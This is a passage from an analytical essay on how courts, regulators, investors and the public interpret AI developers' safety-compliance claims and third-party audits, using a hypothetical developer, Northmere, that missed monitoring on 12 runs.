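People who relied on the report would find it difficult to sue the auditor in California. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors had put money into Osborne Computer after its auditor, Arthur Young, gave a clean opinion on its accounts. The company soon went bankrupt. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care in negligence only to its client. Other people can sue for fraud, or for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular transaction. A hospital that bought Northmere's model after reading the auditor's report online would probably have no negligence claim, unless the auditor knew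 the report was for that purchase.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who may check AI developers and how much a favourable result should count. One of them, AB 1405, proposed a register of AI auditors and rules on what their reports should contain. Registration makes it easier to find out who an auditor is and to complain about a bad one, but it does not show that the auditor can read a model's logs. The rules on reports would be more useful if they required auditors to disclose their scope and methods, because a court could then see how much the conclusion covered.

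The original version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. It would have given the developer much more protection than a good audit report does under ordinary law, where the report is one piece of evidence among many.

Its supporters could argue that few developers will pay for demanding reviews unless they get something in return, and that specialists can update their standards faster than a legislature can. But developers may choose the most lenient verifier. The PIP case shows another problem, since the certifier had approved the quality system, not the implants. An approval that never covered the defect should not make a patient's claim harder. A state that wants to reward certification should limit the legal benefit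 to what the verifier examined, and withdraw it if the developer hid relevant evidence.

### What the EU Code proves

The European Commission and EU member states assessed the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI as adequate in August 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. A signature shows only that the company has committed to follow the Code.

Actually following the Code carries more legal weight. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, a developer may rely on an approved code to demonstrate that it meets its legal obligations until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written to support the law. A developer that conforms to such a standard is legally presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers. Following the Code creates no such presumption, and under the Code's own terms, adherence "does not constitute conclusive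 evidence of compliance" with the Act. A developer that stays outside the Code, like Meta, has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

The Code's chapter on safety and security also requires signatories to assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that the framework, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The developer must assess whether the framework is still adequate, identify any times it did not follow the framework and explain why, and say how it will fix any problems. The yearly assessment that OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework follows this rule.

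The Commission could therefore compare a developer's claim that "we comply with the Code" with the developer's own internal document. Northmere's assessment would have to list the 12 missed runs. If the company's website claimed full compliance in the same month, Northmere would have trouble explaining the difference.

The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600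 million, compared with California's $1 million.

The Commission fines developers for breaking the AI Act, not the Code, but it must take commitments made under the Code into account when setting the size of a fine. A developer could in principle miss one of the Code's measures and still meet its legal duty another way. It could also be found in breach of the Act despite following the Code carefully, although the regulator would then have to explain why following a Code it had approved was not enough.

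Under another EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct is always unfair. A trader that has signed can also mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in the code, if it advertised that it was bound by the code and the breach would be likely to affect their decisions. The commitment must be "firm" and "capable of being verified", not aspirational. The directive protects only consumers, and authorities have not established how these rules apply to the AI Code.

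### The general law of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against a misleading safety claim without an AI statute. Under the test in its 1983 policy statement, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money.

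Under this test, the FTC considers a text's overall impression, so it may not be enough for a developer to show that each sentence is true. If reasonable readers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company can be liable for the false one. In its discarded draft, Northmere claimed full compliance and soon afterward truthfully mentioned tests by independent experts, so many readers would have thought that the experts had confirmed the compliance.

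A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. "We monitored every run" would be deceptive if nobody at Northmere had first compared the runs with the monitoring records, even if a later count showed that every run had a record.

Materiality would be harder to prove. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not care whether the developer monitored an internal hacking test, but a bank that connects the same model to its computer systems might well choose another supplier if it learned the developer had not. However, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, so a developer that advertises its monitoring will have trouble arguing that customers didn't care about it.

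The closest precedent is the FTC's 2014 case against TRUSTe, a certifier that sold privacy seals for websites to display as evidence that they met its standards. TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every company each year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process.

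TRUSTe had claimed to carry out a yearly procedure, and the FTC alleged that it often hadn't. The FTC did not have to show that any of those websites had misused people's data. A programme claim can therefore carry legal risk even if it promises no particular outcome. A reviewer who wrote "we test this developer's monitoring every year" and then skipped a year would be in much the same position, as would a developer that skipped a quarterly review it claimed to have held.

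States have their own deception laws. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains how existing law, including the Unfair Competition Law, applies to AI. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June 2026 under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. A developer that publishes one statement for the whole country may have to defend it under many such laws.

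### What investors can sue over

Investors can sue when a false statement has affected the price of their shares, and American courts have decided many more cases about corporate compliance under securities law than under any AI law. Securities law increasingly matters to AI developers. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic filed an amended version of the registration statement that American companies need to sell shares to the public.

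In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer after regulators barred it from enrolling new Medicare patients because of serious compliance failures. Cigna had told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules and expected to keep devoting significant resources to compliance. Its code of ethics stressed the importance of following the law. A federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case. It called the statements in the code of ethics "a textbook example of puffery", the legal term for claims too vague or promotional for a reasonable person to rely on. It also considered the statements about policies and resources generic, especially because Cigna had surrounded them with warnings about how complicated the rules were.

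Specific statements about safety can expose a company to investor claims, as the litigation against BP shows. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, BP told investors about the progress of its safety reforms, including a new Operating Management System. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people. Investors alleged that BP had promoted the system without making clear that it did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas allowed some of the claims about process safety to go forward because investors could have understood BP to be describing actual progress on an existing system.

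The judge did not find that BP had committed fraud. In 2015 an appeals court upheld his refusal to let investors who bought before the explosion sue as one class over these statements. Some might have bought the shares even knowing about the greater risk, so each would have had to prove a separate loss. Investors got further than they did against Cigna, but still faced long and expensive litigation.

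The claim against BP concerned scope. Northmere would risk the same claim if it told investors that its monitoring system covered frontier training when the system did not cover the team that used rented machines.

Writing "we believe" may protect a developer only partly. In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

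Applied to Northmere's discarded draft, these cases suggest roughly the following:

| Phrase | Probable treatment in court |
|---|---|
| "Northmere takes safety extremely seriously" | Puffery |
| "We believe we are in full compliance" | An opinion, but misleading if nobody had checked the records or if the signatories knew about the 12 runs |
| "We closely monitor our frontier models" | A statement of fact with a disputable meaning, against which the two unmonitored hacking tests would count |
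| "We have seen no evidence of dangerous behaviour" | Literally true but probably misleading, because nobody had monitored the runs most likely to show it |

The statement that Northmere eventually published would be much harder to attack as misleading, but in it the company admits that it broke duty 14.

### Does liability make the wording vaguer?

If Cigna avoided liability because its statements were generic, while BP had to defend its specific ones, cautious lawyers will advise companies to keep their statements generic. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly argued that AI companies have an incentive to say nothing about catastrophic risk, because a court might find any statement about it misleading.

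The lawsuits of November 2026 give developers more reason to keep quiet about risks, because the complaints use their past warnings against them. The nonprofits quote Sam Altman's remark from 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. They also quote a warning in Anthropic's registration statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. California cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, as evidence that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable.

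But silence protects a company less than it seems to. Once a case is under way, the other side can usually demand internal emails, which will show what staff knew even if nobody said it publicly. California also counts OpenAI's lack of transparency against it. And large developers are not allowed to stay silent, since SB 53 requires them to publish a framework covering subjects such as their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside evaluators. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

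These rules guarantee that a framework exists and covers the listed subjects, but they allow it to be full of vague words like "appropriate". Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for the law and a separate, more detailed voluntary policy. This looks like the caution that people worried about, although the company had other reasons for keeping the two apart.

Research on company reports suggests that liability can also improve disclosure. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard studied the warnings about business risks that American companies give their investors. While these warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more risks, updated the text more from year to year and wrote more readably. After regulators made the warnings compulsory, the other companies caught up. In *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation* (2011), Jonathan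 Rogers, Andrew Van Buskirk and Sarah Zechman found that companies sued by shareholders had used more optimistic language than others in similar circumstances. Together, these findings give lawyers reason to advise companies to disclose more risks and use less optimistic language.

This evidence only partly carries over to AI. Securities law protects companies that give meaningful warnings alongside their forecasts, so more detailed warnings give companies more protection from liability. But a safety framework consists largely of promises about the company's own conduct, and more detailed promises are easier to break.

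Legal risk seems to encourage vague wording in promises, but mostly not in reports of what a company has done. When a developer describes last year's conduct, giving the count and the exceptions protects it legally because readers have little left to misunderstand. Vague verbs offer that protection when it writes next year's framework. Legislators could specify some of the duties themselves, such as a minimum standard for monitoring, so that a company could not escape them through careful drafting.

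A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that only just counts as large under SB 53, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. That seems too little to frighten a company into silence, and it is also too little to make one keep an expensive promise. The possibility of a long investigation, a court order or a claim for lost profits probably has more influence on how companies word their statements.

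The harder problem is that Northmere gives California the evidence for a penalty when it discloses its 12 missed runs, while a company that never counted its runs has nothing to disclose. The good-faith exception does not help, because Northmere's statement is true and the penalty would be for breaching the framework. SB 53 ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation but makes no express allowance for a company that finds, reports and repairs its own failure, though it should. A prosecutor can already choose to be lenient with such a company, but a lawyer advising Northmere on 20 January would want that leniency in writing before letting the chief executive sign.

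## How the public, customers and the press read the statements

A court would read Northmere's statement and the auditor's opinion in full, but most other people will see only a headline, a line on a sales page or a tick on a procurement form, and guess the rest. Accountants have worried about such guesses since the 1970s. They use the term "audit expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors provide. One cause is that the public misunderstands what auditors do.

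### What the gap consists of

ACCA, the accountants' professional body, surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries for *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019). Asked to pick the auditor's role from four descriptions, 34% correctly chose giving an opinion on whether a company's accounts are true and fair. In the UK only 25% did, no better than random guessing. The options were fairly similar, so some of those who chose wrongly probably understood much of what auditors do. But in all three wrong answers the auditor "verifies" the accounts, which suggests that people often mistake an opinion for proof.

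In the same survey, 55% agreed that if auditors did their job as they should, companies wouldn't fail. ACCA summarised this as a belief that following existing auditing standards would prevent company failure. But the question didn't mention existing standards, and some people may have meant that auditors should do more than the standards require.

Researchers usually divide the gap into three parts. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews decades of surveys, including a 1993 New Zealand survey by Brenda Porter. Porter attributed 50% of the gap to deficient standards, meaning that people reasonably expected work that no rule required. She attributed another 34% to unreasonable expectations and 16% to auditors' perceived failure to do their existing job. A 2017 survey in Libya found almost the same split.

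Suppose a hospital buys Northmere's model because the company's website describes it as "independently audited":

- If the hospital thinks the auditor has guaranteed that the model will never cause harm, its expectation is unreasonable.
- If it thinks the auditor checked whether monitoring would catch a dangerous action, it is asking for something sensible that duty 14 doesn't require.
- If it relies on the auditor's promise to check every hacking test, and the auditor skipped some, the auditor has performed badly.

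Explaining audits better would help only with the first of these. ACCA concedes that some accountants have used public ignorance as a reason to resist change, and AI developers could easily do the same. They also write most of their own criteria, so deficient standards are probably at least as large a part of the problem for them.

Even people who deal with auditors misjudge what they do. Quick cites a Dutch study in which people who prepare company accounts thought auditors used lower materiality thresholds than they did, and so expected them to care about smaller errors. Northmere's customers could make the same mistake when they read "in all material respects". But readers don't always trust too much. In an Australian study, auditors considered financial forecasts more reliable than users did.

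### Can readers tell the levels of assurance apart?

Readers seem to notice the difference between reasonable and limited assurance but give it too little weight. *Managing Expectations* (2025) compared MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, with experienced auditors. The experiment varied the level of assurance on a company's sustainability information and whether the company had written its report for investors or a wider audience. The students were less confident under limited assurance, but their adjustment looked too small compared with the auditors'. An earlier version of the paper reported that investors could distinguish the levels whichever audience the report was for.

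*Assurance on CSR reports* describes an experiment on corporate social responsibility reports in which bank directors could also tell the levels of assurance apart, and preferred reasonable assurance. The researchers called their results highly significant but warned that their groups were quite small. Small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, which is a reason to trust the direction of this effect more than its size.

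Assurance doesn't always impress people. *Do nonprofessional investors value the assurance* describes two laboratory experiments on integrated reports, which combine financial and other information. Master's students invested significantly more when a report had assurance. Among managers of large corporations, assurance either had no effect or reduced investment, depending on the statistical model. The experiments compared reports with and without assurance, not different levels of assurance. Still, the results give reason not to assume that students react like experienced buyers.

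Readers can also misjudge what an audit covers. In an American study that Quick summarises, many professional and amateur investors wrongly thought auditors had checked information outside the financial statements. The professionals were better at identifying which parts of the statements auditors had checked.

Sustainability reports are a reasonable comparison for safety frameworks, since in both cases an accountant may be giving an opinion on something other than money. If Northmere's auditor gave reasonable assurance on duty 14 and limited assurance on the rest, readers would probably notice the difference but trust the limited assurance too much. The experiments may understate the problem, because their participants had the assurance report in front of them, while many of Northmere's customers would see only the word "audited".

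### Seals and privacy policies

A seal gives readers even less information than a headline. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman studied websites certified by TRUSTe, the privacy seal company that the FTC later pursued for skipping annual checks. He used safety ratings from a firm called SiteAdvisor, which looked for problems such as spam after registration and unwanted software in downloads. By its ratings, 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites tested.

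Edelman argued that a dubious website has more to gain from a seal than one that people already trust, and that a lenient certifier will approve it. He found better results for BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, so the problem was not with seals in general. His study has limits. Nearly 95% of the TRUSTe sites passed, SiteAdvisor tested for some things that a privacy seal isn't meant to cover, and Edelman was an adviser to SiteAdvisor. But a visitor could reasonably think that a seal with "trust" in its name covered unwanted software.

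These percentages don't apply to frontier AI. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law will cover perhaps a dozen companies, which is too few for a comparison like Edelman's, and most of them are well known. Edelman's explanation applies better, because a developer with a poor reputation has the most to gain from a lenient reviewer. Illinois will require the audit but let developers choose their auditors.

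Surveys about privacy policies come closer to showing what people infer from a safety framework. In 2003 Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania found that 57% of American adults who used the internet at home believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of internet users thought that a privacy policy ensured that the company kept all the information it collected confidential. Both beliefs are mistaken, because a privacy policy can state that the company sells the data. In 2015 Turow and his colleagues tested the claim about sharing again, with the words "without my permission" added, and 65% did not know that it was false.

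Many people think a privacy policy is a promise of privacy. Readers could make the same mistake with "Northmere has published a safety framework", which is only an adoption claim but contains the word "safety". People misunderstood privacy policies even after years of experience with them, so familiarity alone probably won't help. The 57% figure is not an estimate of how many people would misread a safety framework, because the surveys didn't ask about one.

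### What people read about the Illinois audit

Descriptions of an audit can quickly depart from what the law requires, as happened in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's law requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on safety frameworks. MeriTalk's Lisbeth Perez paraphrased the governor's office as describing "safety audits of covered AI systems". Similar wording appeared in headlines from the Washington Examiner (*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*), StateScoop (*Illinois governor signs AI safety law requiring audits of frontier models*) and PYMNTS (*Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*).

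Specialists also disagreed about what the audit examines. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) connects it with model risks, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a check on compliance. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), classifies it as a test. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditor will not evaluate a model's capability or whether its safeguards are adequate.

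| Source | Description of the audit | What a reader could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | "third-party safety audits" of AI models | The auditor tests every model for danger |
| PYMNTS | Companies must "prove their most powerful systems are safe" before release | No model can reach the public until an auditor approves it |
| Crowell & Moring | Audits "examining model risks and mitigations" | The auditor decides whether the safeguards are strong enough |
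| Digital Policy Alert | "Testing requirement" | The law sets tests that models have to pass |
| Latham & Watkins | "annual compliance audit" | The audit covers every duty in the Act |
| NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights | A check of compliance with the developer's own framework | A developer could pass with an almost empty framework |

PYMNTS's account is the furthest from the statute. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, but audits are yearly, so customers could be using a model for months before an auditor looks at the records of its release. The same article reports that advocates want future laws to include experts who can judge whether a model is ready for release, which might seem unnecessary if companies already had to prove their models safe.

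Crowell & Moring's wording has some basis. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, so an auditor will see records of that work. But the auditor checks that work for compliance, not adequacy. The NYU description is the best of the six. Its only fault is that it is slightly narrow, because the section also requires the framework to address ten subjects and covers transparency reports and misleading statements.

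Some of the loose wording came from lawyers who clearly understood the statute. The full title of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) includes the phrase "third-party audits of AI models", but the article quotes the correct wording about compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) first refers to safety audits of models and later to an audit of compliance with the framework requirements. "Audits of AI developers" is much more accurate and hardly longer, and Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) fit similar wording into a newspaper headline, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* They run an AI assurance company and have an interest in the market for audits, but they correctly explained that the auditor checks whether a company followed its safety plan.

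Both the governor and the law's opponents also had political reasons to describe the audits in broader terms. The governor could take credit for a stronger law if the audits were about the safety of AI systems, and opponents could make the law sound more burdensome. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The NYU center called the audit "relatively modest" when defending the law against its critics.

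Dougherty also quoted one of the clearest explanations of the audit, from Scott Wisor, a policy director at the advocacy group Secure AI who helped shape the bill. Wisor pointed out that a developer could do everything in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. But the same article put the law's threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 million instead of $1 billion, and PYMNTS, which credited the Associated Press, gave the same wrong figure. Both articles also reported that New York requires a single audit, but the NYU center reports that negotiators removed that requirement.

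In 2028 an auditor may report that Northmere "substantially complied" with its safety framework. Customers who remember the phrase "safety audits of AI models" will think that Northmere's models passed a safety test, although the auditor will not have said so.

### What is known about trust in audited AI

A few researchers have directly studied how people respond to seals on AI. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, and found that a label could increase people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, found that seals generally did not affect trust, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted verification more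 than any other kind of seal the researchers asked about, but understood it the least.

A 2023 survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG covered more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, and about three-quarters said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms were in place. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, since few people would tell a pollster that checks make no difference to them.

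None of this research concerns frontier safety frameworks. It mostly measures how much people trust a system, but in Northmere's case it would be more useful to measure whether they know what the auditor checked. A customer who trusts Northmere's model more because of an audit of its monitoring records may have judged well or misunderstood the audit, and a trust score can't show which.

Business customers mostly use ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports to screen suppliers. A buyer's security team asks for them before the company signs a contract, often along with a questionnaire. A trained buyer would check which system a SOC 2 report covers, read the exceptions, and look for the controls that the customer must operate itself. The accounting profession restricts SOC 2 reports to people with enough knowledge to understand them, and has a shorter report, SOC 3, for the general public.

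There is little published evidence on how carefully buyers read these documents, and many businesses don't read them at all. In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024*, only 11% of businesses said they reviewed the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers. A bank short of time could collect Northmere's ISO certificate and SOC 2 report and record AI safety as checked, even if neither document covered the monitoring of Northmere's research runs.

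### Which remedies change understanding?

Auditors have tried longer, plainer reports as a remedy, with mixed results in Quick's review. In one British experiment, an expanded audit report changed MBA students' perceptions but also raised their expectations about matters the report didn't mention. The researchers called this a halo effect. In Australia, new wording removed some misunderstandings and created others. A later British study found that an expanded report narrowed the gap between readers' and auditors' views overall but widened it on some points. A clear explanation of Northmere's monitoring could therefore make readers more confident about its protection of model weights, even though nobody had checked that protection.

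Teaching people about audits works better. Irish students misunderstood audits much less after taking an auditing course or module. Quick objects that nobody can send millions of people on a course, but relatively few people buy AI models for banks and hospitals, and their employers could train them.

A box headed "What this does not cover" might counter the halo effect, though the evidence on disclaimers is discouraging. In the United States, dietary supplements sold with certain health claims must carry a notice that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated those claims. In a 2007 study, Tonya Dodge and Annette Kaufman found that such disclaimers did not change how safe or effective people thought a supplement was. Readers probably skip standard warnings or don't understand their implications.

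Readers make better use of specific facts when they are set out in a table. In a randomised trial published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch gave some people a one-page table of the benefits and side effects of two heartburn drugs, while others saw the drugs' real advertisements. Asked which drug they would take, 68% of the first group chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of the second. In a 2010 study of 764 people by Patrick Kelley and colleagues, those who used a standardised privacy table found information more accurately and quickly than those who read an ordinary privacy policy. Neither study involved audits, but both suggest that statements about safety frameworks should give readers the numbers in a fixed format.

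Graded labels can influence buyers' choices, but the effect depends on the scale. The EU once extended its energy label for appliances from A–G to grades as high as A+++. Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen found that German consumers choosing a television gave energy efficiency less weight under the new scale. The EU began returning to A–G in 2021. Even a well-designed scale would mislead buyers who mistake an AI assurance level for a grade of the model's safety, and there is no good evidence that a footnote would correct them.

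Since most people will see only a sentence or two, Northmere should put the result and the main limit where a journalist would copy them:

> Northmere failed to monitor 12 of its 1,200 model runs last year, including two hacking tests. The auditor checked whether Northmere monitored its runs, not whether its models are safe.

Northmere should also test this wording before publication. It could adapt the design of *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level* (Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues, 2023), which divided 436 American amateur investors into four groups, varying the level of assurance and whether the sustainability assurance report was separate from the financial one. Northmere could vary the level of assurance and whether the two sentences appear, then ask each group whether the auditor had tested the models. If many people still answered yes, it would need to rewrite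 the sentences.
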